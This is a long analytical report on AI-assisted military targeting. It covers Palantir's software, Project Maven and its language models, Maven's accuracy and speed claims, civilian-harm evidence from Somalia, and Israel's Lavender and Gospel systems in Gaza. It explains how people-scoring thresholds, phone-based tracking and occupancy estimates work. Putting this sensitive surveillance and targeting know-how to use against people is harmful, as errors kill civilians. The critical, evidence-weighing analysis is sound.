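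The records also contained errors. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had collected under the new law, because of "technical irregularities" in what the companies had sent. It later stopped using the programme. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, in a statement in the board's 2020 report, put the programme's cost at more than $100 million over three years. They said the errors had recurred despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them.

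Charlie Savage of the *New York Times* reported, citing the board's findings, that the programme had given the FBI new information only twice. The FBI looked into one person and took no further action, and it opened an investigation based on the other lead. The programme cost about $50 million for each new lead. The NSA attributed the failure to the difficulty of using records that phone companies had created for their own business purposes. SKYNET also relied on phone companies' records, but nobody has published an audit of those records.

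## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

SKYNET and the Real Time Regional Gateway worked mostly on phone records. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan also had patrol reports, interrogation notes, fingerprints from bomb parts and photographs of captured papers, scattered across databases that did not work together. Palantir, a California company founded in 2003 with early funding from the CIA's venture capital fund, sold them software that could hold all of this material. The same design is now the basis of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes.

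### Objects and links

Palantir's first military product, later named Gotham, stores information as objects, properties and links. An object is a person, phone, vehicle, place, document or event. Properties, such as a man's name or a bomb's trigger type, describe an object. Each link joins two objects and has a type, such as "owns" or "attended". Properties and links keep a reference to the report they came from, so a user who doubts one can check the report.

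The chart in Tikrit was a drawing that someone had to update by hand. Palantir's software could show the same stored objects as a chart, a map or a timeline. When an analyst added a phone number to a man's record, everyone who shared the database got the change, and a mistaken merge of two men's records spread just as quickly. The software kept the original records, so users could undo a merge, but someone first had to notice the mistake.

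Roadside bombs suited this design well because every attack left physical evidence that troops could record. Suppose a patrol finds a bomb that failed to explode. An analyst creates an event with a time and place, and links it to photographs of the trigger and a fingerprint from the bomb's tape. A search for similar triggers within 20 kilometres returns 12 other bombs. The same fingerprint is on two of them, and it matches a man whom soldiers detained and released the year before. His file contains a phone number, and one of the phone's regular contacts owns a shop that sells the electrical parts used in the bombs.

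An analyst could do all this on paper in a few weeks. But the evidence in the file is biased. Fingerprints survive mostly on bombs that fail or that troops find in time, so the file has the most information about careless bomb-makers. Similar triggers may come from a shared supplier rather than a shared builder, and the shopkeeper may sell parts to half the district.

Samuel Reading, a former Marine who used the software in Afghanistan, told *Forbes* in 2013 that with it, "You will know every single bad guy in your area." A database can't do that, because it holds only people whom somebody has reported. But his enthusiasm was common among users, which put the Army in an awkward position.

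### The Army's rival system

The Army was already building its own software, the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A), and had spent more than $2 billion on it by 2012. It was supposed to connect hundreds of sources, including imagery, intercepts, weather and terrain data. In July 2010 Michael Flynn, the coalition's senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analytical software, arguing that the lack of it was causing deaths.

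In 2012 the Army's test command surveyed users in the units that had Palantir's software, and more than nine in ten called it effective. In its April report, the command recommended installing more of the software and criticised DCGS-A as hard to learn. The Army withdrew that report, ordered staff to destroy copies, and issued a new version in May without the recommendation.

The Army's testers also tested DCGS-A in an operational trial that year. They judged it neither effective nor suitable for use in operations, and vulnerable to cyber-attack. The Army removed the part that handled top-secret data, and in December the Pentagon approved the rest for deployment.

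These results support the soldiers' complaints about DCGS-A better than they support Palantir. Most of the surveyed people who had the software liked it, but the survey did not measure whether they reached more accurate conclusions. The Army also had a fair argument that the two products did different jobs. Palantir's was mainly good at linking records, while DCGS-A also had to process raw data from the Army's own sensors.

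The Army again planned to pay contractors to develop the next version of DCGS-A. Palantir sued in June 2016, citing a 1994 law that requires agencies to consider commercial products first. That October, Judge Marian Blank Horn of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not properly examined whether a commercial product could meet its needs. She did not rule on which software was better. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2018. After Horn's ruling, the Army held a competition, which Palantir won in March 2019.

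### Teaching software to watch drone video

Neither system helped much with video. US drones recorded far more of it than analysts could watch, and an analyst who stares at an empty road for hours will miss things. In April 2017 Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven to use software to analyze some of the footage.

Maven uses computer vision. People draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label each box "truck", "person" or "building". Training adjusts a neural network to match these boxes and labels. The network then draws a box around each object it detects in new video, with a label and a confidence score, and the system displays the boxes whose scores pass a threshold. Maven's first models covered 38 kinds of object.

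The US military began using Maven's models in war in December 2017. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, told *Defense One* that month that his team had reworked the algorithm six times in its first five days in the field, because the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. A model learns what a truck looks like against the backgrounds in its training images, so its accuracy can fall sharply in a new country.

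Google supplied some of the early technology and told its staff that the software only flagged images for people to review. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and in June it announced that it would not renew the contract. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) later supported the employees' concern. According to a review of the book in Inside Story, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the work, sought support for Maven by presenting it as an intelligence project rather than a targeting one, though better intelligence would logically lead to better targeting. Cukor had served in Afghanistan, where he saw soldiers and civilians die because of poor intelligence. The reviewer says Cukor's team concentrated on protecting soldiers and seems to have given civilian casualties little attention.

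Several contractors built the vision models. Palantir took on the display that combined their results with other data, and this display became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences.

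### From detection to damage report

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes the display from Palantir's public demonstrations. The display draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. A hypothetical missile launcher illustrates how a target might move through it.

1. A vision model finds a long vehicle in a satellite image and puts a yellow outline around it, which marks a potential target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike.
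2. The software shows what other sources hold on the same spot, perhaps a radar emission an hour earlier and a report from last week of a missile unit nearby. A person judges whether these all concern the same vehicle.
3. If she thinks they do, she turns the detection into a target nomination, and it joins a list with other proposals.
4. A program called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or artillery unit should attack, and with which munition.
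5. An officer approves or rejects the strike. Software of this kind can then write the order in the right format and send it to the unit.
6. After the attack, the user records the result in the same system.

Before Maven, staff had to copy coordinates between programs that did not share data. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports. Combining them saves time and reduces retyping errors. But each handover also gave someone new a chance to look at the target.

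The sixth step, assessment, deserves as much care as the others. Commando Bolt crews in Laos could seldom tell what they had hit, and satellites and drones have made that much easier, at least for vehicles. But if a water tanker was mislabeled as a launcher, a picture of the burnt wreck will not show the mistake, and the software may record a destroyed launcher. An assessor who sees the original label before examining the wreck cannot check that label independently.

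Of the five functions, the software does the searching and much of the linking and scoring. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. That leaves people with nominating and approving. The division is less clear in practice, because a yellow box is already close to a proposal and the user may need only a few clicks to make it a nomination.

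### What language models added

The military added large language models, which produce and summarise text, to handle written material such as interrogation reports, which vision models cannot read. Anthropic's Claude was the first to run in Maven. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, summarising Defense News, cites officials who said the system processed about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that many pages at two minutes each would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

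According to BBC sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the models received text and data from satellite images and drone footage, helped identify possible military targets, and helped prepare one-page reports for senior officers. A commander who reads only the report depends on the model to have included any doubts about the intelligence. In Palantir's object model each fact keeps its source, but a summary can merge an informant's rumour and a confirmed sighting into one claim unless it cites both sources.

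Some intelligence reports now reach readers without a person having written or checked them. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven at the time, said that "no human hands" took part in one type of report his agency had begun sending out. A routine notice that the number of ships in a port has changed may need no editor, but the risk grows if a later analyst cites it as though a colleague had written it.

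Accounts differ on which model Maven now uses. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said on 10 September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said that the military was still using Claude in October, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon then announced that it had stopped using all Anthropic products.

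Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has since given the fullest list of replacements. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he told CBS the department relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that users can run on their own computers. So by late 2026 Maven uses several models, and Claude is probably not among them.

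The change matters beyond the companies' revenue because an error rate measured on one model is weak evidence of its successor's. In a public comparison of the models, Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no error rates.

### How accurate is the vision?

The best-known accuracy figures come from the 18th Airborne Corps, and Manson reported them in Bloomberg in February 2024. The corps' analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy could drop below 30%.

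How much software that detects 60% of tanks helps analysts depends on how they use it. In this example, a large set of images contains 100 tanks, analysts recognise 84% of the tanks they look at, and their errors are assumed to be unrelated to the software's. If analysts look only at what the software has flagged, they see 60 tanks and recognise about 50. If they look at every image and use the software to catch what they missed, they find about 94, because both miss only about 6% of the tanks (16% × 40%).

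Their errors will overlap, because good camouflage fools both analysts and software. If the software finds only tanks that the analysts would have found anyway, analysts who look only at flagged images find 60 tanks, and those who look at every image find 84. Whether the errors are unrelated or overlap completely, analysts who look only at flagged images find fewer than the 84 tanks they would find without software. Analysts who keep looking at every image gain about ten tanks if the errors are unrelated, and none if they overlap completely. The defence of Maven is that nobody has time to look at every image, so for most of them the alternative to a search that finds 60% of the tanks is no search. That is a good argument for using the software on images that would otherwise go unread, but not for taking analysts off the images they already read.

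The Bloomberg figures also don't include the false-alarm rate. As with the couriers in Pakistan, even a low rate could produce more false alarms than there are tanks if the images contain thousands of other large vehicles, and a user would then be right to reject most of the boxes.

Early models did worse in unfamiliar places. According to Manson's book, the first generation's detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The models have very probably improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures that would show by how much.

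### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a comparison the military often cites. The figure comes from a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, whose researchers had unusually good access to the corps.

The comparison is strong evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, and the saving would be remarkable even if the researchers were off by a factor of five. But the measurement is rough. The staff of 2003 were running an invasion and protecting their own troops, which the corps in 2022 was not doing. Computers and communications had also improved for other reasons in those 19 years. The 20 people in 2022 relied on engineers and image labellers whom the count leaves out.

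The claims about speed have grown with each year:

| Claim | Source of the claim | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 30 targets an hour without Maven, 80 with it | A targeting officer, 2024 | 2 minutes, then 45 seconds |
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | Whitworth, 2026 | 72 seconds each, if 20 people share them |
| 1,000 strikes planned by one person in four hours, instead of 50 people in two weeks | Sankar, 2026 | 14 seconds |

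The officer in the first row told Manson how he agreed with the software's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A trained person can probably confirm in 45 seconds that a box contains a tank in open country, but nobody could find out in that time why a particular building is on the list, when anyone last checked it, and who is inside now.

Sankar's 14 seconds cannot include such checks either. He may be counting only the planning, which matches aircraft and munitions to targets that others have already vetted. If so, the comparison is fair for that task, but it leaves out the time spent on vetting, which may also have been shortened.

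The military first used Maven on this scale in the Iran war of 2026, in which a US strike hit a school in Minab. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Maven enabled the processing of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and UA.News reports more than 2,000 targets struck in 96 hours. DefenseScoop's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, said Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

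That is about 340 a day. The Air Force counted 19,898 aimpoints struck in the 30 days from 19 March 2003, or about 660 a day, without Maven. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one target can have several aimpoints and most of the 2003 strikes supported ground troops. Still, the daily total depends on aircraft, crews and bombs, and a large air force could reach a high rate with people and paper. Maven seems to have reduced the number of people needed to supply the list of targets, so the number of strikes alone cannot show how well the software performed.

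The number of Maven users is uncertain. The Pentagon says it rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported 20,000 active users, four times the March 2024 total, which implies 5,000 then. Yet Sankar told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. Some of these figures probably count account holders and others only active users.

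### Airwars' study of Somalia

If software makes strikes more accurate, the effect should be visible in records of civilian harm. On 18 November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records such harm, and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that looked for this effect. The study starts from Manson's report that Maven's models reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. US special forces there were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. The project's engineers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

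The design is a simple before-and-after comparison. Airwars took the two years before December 2017 and the two years after, and counted the strikes attributed to US forces and the minimum number of civilians reported killed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the results, from which it is easy to work out the deaths per strike:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
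|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike for the other 19.

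The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to a little over 30 of 153 (one in five), but the rise could be due to chance. If the true rate had not changed, a gap that large would still appear about one time in four. A few very deadly strikes could also account for much of the difference in deaths.

Maven was not the only change in this period. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted stricter Obama-era rules, The Intercept (2019) reported. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that those rules had required near certainty before a strike. The government also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used private contractors more. US Africa Command declared 35 strikes in 2017, up from fewer than 20 in 2016. Most of the 2017 strikes came before Maven arrived, so the rise had already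 started, and the looser rules applied during the last nine months of the "before" period.

The counting may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, when Airwars took over the work. Better monitoring in the later years would raise the number of reported deaths even if the real number stayed the same. The same page listed at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that Airwars rated as fairly reported or that the US military confirmed. The study's two periods total 104 deaths in just four years, so it seems to include weaker allegations, unless Airwars has since added or upgraded incidents.

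The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. The article concedes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm. It does support the narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. If the software had made strikes much safer, deaths per strike should have fallen, unless looser rules or better reporting cancelled out the improvement.

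Total deaths can also rise even if a tool works. If Maven had halved the deaths per strike but helped commanders carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths would still have risen by half. Shabibi's argument that one of Maven's goals was to increase the number of strikes is therefore important, though in Somalia the political decision to strike more came first.

### The van at Barisha

The study's most detailed case is the US special forces raid on the night of 26 October 2019 on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. According to Manson, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

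Three men were inside, and the survivor said they had finished their day's work at an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened another review after an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results.

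On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. People decided that the vehicle was a threat, in the dark, during a raid on the most wanted man in the world. But without the detection, the van might well have driven past unnoticed. A detector that finds more vehicles gives people more decisions to make, and if their judgement is no better than before, more correct detections will lead to more wrong strikes. Accuracy figures for tanks cannot measure this effect, because they only cover whether the software identifies objects correctly.

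### The case that Maven protects civilians

Palantir answered the study by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests that faster and more accurate vetting could give commanders more assurance before they strike. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study from CNA, a US defence research centre, complained that the debate had mostly been about keeping AI from being indiscriminate rather than about how it might protect civilians. Software built to protect civilians might warn of people entering a strike area, which is a different task from finding targets.

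Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that large human staffs with careful procedures also make terrible mistakes, citing NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A system like Maven might have helped in Kunduz but not in Belgrade. The crew over Kunduz had taken off without the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, and a display with the building outlined in blue might have saved the people inside. In Belgrade, the military's databases did not show the embassy at its current address, so a faster system using the same databases would have led to the strike sooner.

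CSET's own research points to the same weakness. CSET considers data the main obstacle to extending such systems, as much of it sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep. It proposes that the Pentagon use similar software to supply ammunition and to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions, and it expects savings like those in targeting. Its evidence from the 18th Airborne Corps concerns staff and time, so it neither contradicts nor answers the Airwars report from Somalia.

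A note in each strike's file of whether Maven had proposed the target, and what the reviewer did to check it, would help to settle the argument. The US military does not seem to have kept such notes in a usable form. In February 2024 its aircraft struck militias in Iraq and Syria, killing Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of CENTCOM, the command responsible, told Bloomberg later that month that Maven had helped find the targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that CENTCOM, when asked about the use of AI in those strikes, replied that it "did not know".

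## Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy: target recommendation in Gaza

Maven's best-documented use is recognising objects such as tanks, but the Israeli military's software for the Gaza Strip also rated people. Officers who used one program, Lavender, say it scored almost every resident on how likely they were to be a militant. They say that early in the war they approved bombing people in their homes after checking little more than whether the target was a man. The military says Lavender is a database and that analysts reach their own conclusions.

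The war began on 7 October 2023, when attackers led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. Israel responded by bombing Gaza and then invading it. Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, counts more than 73,000 Palestinians killed, without separating civilians from fighters. The Israeli military considers that total largely accurate and estimates two to three civilian deaths for every fighter, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026).

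### Separate systems, shared data

Press accounts often run the systems together, but they produce different things:

| System | What it covers | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| "The pool" | Intercepts, images, phone and social media records | One store to search |
| Lavender | People | A score for likely membership of an armed group |
| The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) | Buildings, tunnels, rocket launchers | A place to examine as a possible target |
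| Where's Daddy | People already on a list | An alert when the person reaches home |

The fullest account of the shared data comes from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. After Israeli units failed to share information during the 2006 war in Lebanon, Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, and Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency, built a single repository for military intelligence. Some accounts call the program that combines this data Alchemist, but the Post only lists Alchemist among several algorithmic programs, so its exact role is unclear.

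OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Unit 8200 also developed the Gospel, which won an innovation award in 2020. Among other uses, the system compared years of satellite images to find small changes in the ground that might indicate a buried launcher. A former military leader told the Post that this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, says the Gospel also proposed as targets the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military bombed to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

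Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was describing the 11-day operation of May 2021 and counting nominations, not strikes. In November 2023 the military said that the Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets in the new war.

The systems were partly connected. The Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system through which analysts could query the results of other algorithms.

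### How Lavender scored people

Two Israeli officers had described such a system in public before the war. Yossi Sariel, who went on to command Unit 8200, published a book under a pen name in 2021 that explained how to build a "target machine". In February 2023 the head of the unit's AI centre gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists". +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew site Local Call, added the testimony of six intelligence officers. Together they describe this procedure:

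1. Analysts give the program data on people they already believe to be militants.
2. The program works out which features those people have in common. Sariel's examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often moving house.
3. It scores everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble the known militants.
4. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it becomes a potential target.

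Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the talk as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both groups, but here only the known militants have labels. Everyone else is a mixture of civilians and militants whom nobody has found. A standard way to deal with this, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, is:

chance of being a militant = chance of being on the known list ÷ share of all militants who are on the list

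Suppose people with a certain record have a 30% chance of being on the known list. If the list covers half of all militants, their chance of being militants is 60%. If the list covers three-quarters, their chance is 40%. So the score depends on a guess about how many militants remain undiscovered. Nobody has published which guess Lavender uses.

The method works well when the known cases are a fair sample of all cases, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh in calling it "unsubstantiated guesswork". But it seems doubtful that Lavender's training examples were a fair sample. A senior officer, B., told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the examples probably over-represented commanders. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the examples also included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security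 Ministry. Training on these examples would raise the scores of policemen and rescue workers in general.

The war also changed what Lavender's features meant. In peacetime, a man who keeps changing his phone and address may be hiding. On 13 October Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and many of them then changed address, lost phones and borrowed others. The published accounts do not show whether the team retrained Lavender to allow for this.

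### What a lower threshold does

B. said that on days without enough targets, his unit attacked at a lower threshold because commanders kept shouting for more. The table uses invented numbers to show what lowering the threshold could do in a population of 2.3 million that includes 30,000 militants.

| Threshold | Militants on the list | Others on the list | Share of the list who are not militants |
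|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 23,000 | 7,000 | 23% |
| 60 | 26,000 | 24,000 | 48% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 10,000 people, half of whom are not militants. The people added at each step are much less likely to be militants than those on the list as a whole, so an error rate measured at 80 is a poor guide to the error rate at 70.

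### What the officers said

Four of +972's sources said that Lavender listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. According to the investigation, the army at first used the program only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its suggestions by hand and found the program 90% accurate, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

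Applied to 37,000 people, a 10% error rate means 3,700 wrong identifications, or about 0.16% of non-militants in Gaza. A similar rate would have given SKYNET far more false alarms than couriers, but militants were far more common in Gaza. The true number of errors may be higher than 3,700, because the sample behind the 10% figure probably came from a stricter list. B. said the system reached 37,000 "at its peak" and that looser definitions brought in police and civil defence workers. According to +972, the sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which a Hamas policeman has without belonging to its armed wing.

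The best-known figure also comes from B., who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, usually listening to check whether the voice on the phone was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said that phones passed on in this way caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

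Two sources said that officers were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after a week, then rose again. The army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting a senior commander.

Some of the officers defended relying on the software. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument is serious because anger distorts judgement, but people in the same state of mind were choosing the threshold and the number of acceptable civilian deaths.

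The sources disagree about when the mass bombing of junior militants took place. One, E., said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, most of those strikes came before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. The testimony therefore can't show how many people died because of the program.

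### From a name to a house

Intelligence staff could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home. Where's Daddy tracked the people on a list and alerted an officer when one of them arrived home. One source recalled adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The officers said the army preferred to strike targets at home, usually at night with their families present, because the targets were easier to find there.

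Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. As Takhar showed, tracking a phone is not the same as tracking a person. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is military shorthand for collateral damage, a soldier describes the bombing of a flat after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. The soldier said that both of the man's young daughters died, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026).

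Software also helped estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one soldier told the Post, his unit used a simple formula:

occupancy = people now in the district ÷ people who normally live there

The unit estimated how many people remained in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby tower. If the estimate was 25% or less of the original population, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district of 10,000 residents, 2,000 phones give 20% and a green display. But if only two in five of the people still there have a working phone, 5,000 people remain and the true figure is 50%. A district's average also hides the one building where displaced families have gathered. Even a commander who considered every strike conscientiously would have relied on a wrong estimate.

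### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF (2024) described its procedure in a longer statement that June, updated in October 2026. An analyst must independently examine the basis for anything the Gospel suggests, and an entry in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm in that case.

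The military gave a more detailed answer after the film *NAZA*, in which 24 anonymous insiders speak, arguing that such witnesses usually saw only the early intelligence work. A military source quoted in JNS's *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'* said that planners and lawyers who had no part in the initial analysis review a proposed strike before it reaches the commander. The film-makers replied that some of their sources took part in final authorisations.

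The IDF denies that officers could kill a fixed number of civilians per target, but Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reports that the IDF described thresholds above which a more senior commander had to approve a strike. The New York Times found that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. The dispute over civilian deaths is therefore narrower than it sounds, because under the same written rule an officer might weigh each case below the limit or treat the limit as an allowance.

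### What the evidence supports

The military has confirmed that Lavender and the Gospel exist, that the Gospel proposes objects for analysts to examine, and that numerical limits on expected civilian deaths played a part in approvals. It denies trying to predict who is a terrorist, but this is hard to reconcile with a talk in which one of its officers said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool he described was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The officer also said that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions, which fits the military's account.

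The most important support for the officers' account comes from the Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people. Two said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Some of these people may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two investigations may not be independent. The Post also reported that reviews of suggestions from Lavender and the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds should not be taken as the length of every review.

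About 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock. If they worked eight-hour shifts and reviewed only Lavender's 37,000 names, they would finish in about two hours at 20 seconds per name, most of a day at three minutes per name, and 11 weeks at five hours per name.

*NAZA* has 24 witnesses, but it adds less evidence about Lavender than that number might imply, because they discuss different subjects and Abraham was already the main reporter on the program. One witness says Lavender had a 15% error rate and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas. A longer list could well have a higher error rate, though there may be fewer people than phone numbers because one person may have several. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film gives few dates or places and that its subtitles made some statements more definite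 than the spoken Hebrew. Abraham answers that the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material, and that the team verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed.

Academic studies largely depend on the same testimony. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak say they relied especially on Abraham's work and found it technically plausible. Noah Sylvia's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Sylvia adds that even the sort of tool the IDF describes would count as decision support, and that analysts would need to know how reliable its correlations were.

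People also lowered the targeting standard without using Lavender. Former intelligence staff told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that reservists with no intelligence background searched for minor targets by hand. One said they marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. Abandoning Lavender would not have stopped strikes on junior members, but it would probably have slowed them.

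### Clouds, translation and language models

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than in the week before the Hamas attack. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepts, which staff could then check against the military's own targeting systems. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli defence ministry unit after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers. These reports concern the material that goes into targeting and do not show that an American model selected anyone.

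Errors at this stage can still reach a target file. An officer told the Associated Press that several people's profiles contained a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which the system had treated as incriminating. He discovered the error by looking at the document, which was a list of about 1,000 school pupils taking exams.

The Post reports that Unit 8200 reduced its number of Arabic specialists under Sariel, who predicted in a book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years. An internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic software misinterpreted slang. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that analysts could ask it questions. It is unknown whether the unit has used the model to choose targets.

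### The same name on two screens

Suppose Lavender gives a man a score of 85 and two analysts review his name. One opens the intercepts, finds that the man got the phone from his brother in August, and rejects the name. The other hears a male voice and accepts the name. The software did the searching and linking in both cases, but only the first analyst judged the evidence. In the second case, the software's score in effect nominated the man. The IDF's procedure describes the first kind of review and +972's sources describe the second, and both could have happened with the same program on the same day.

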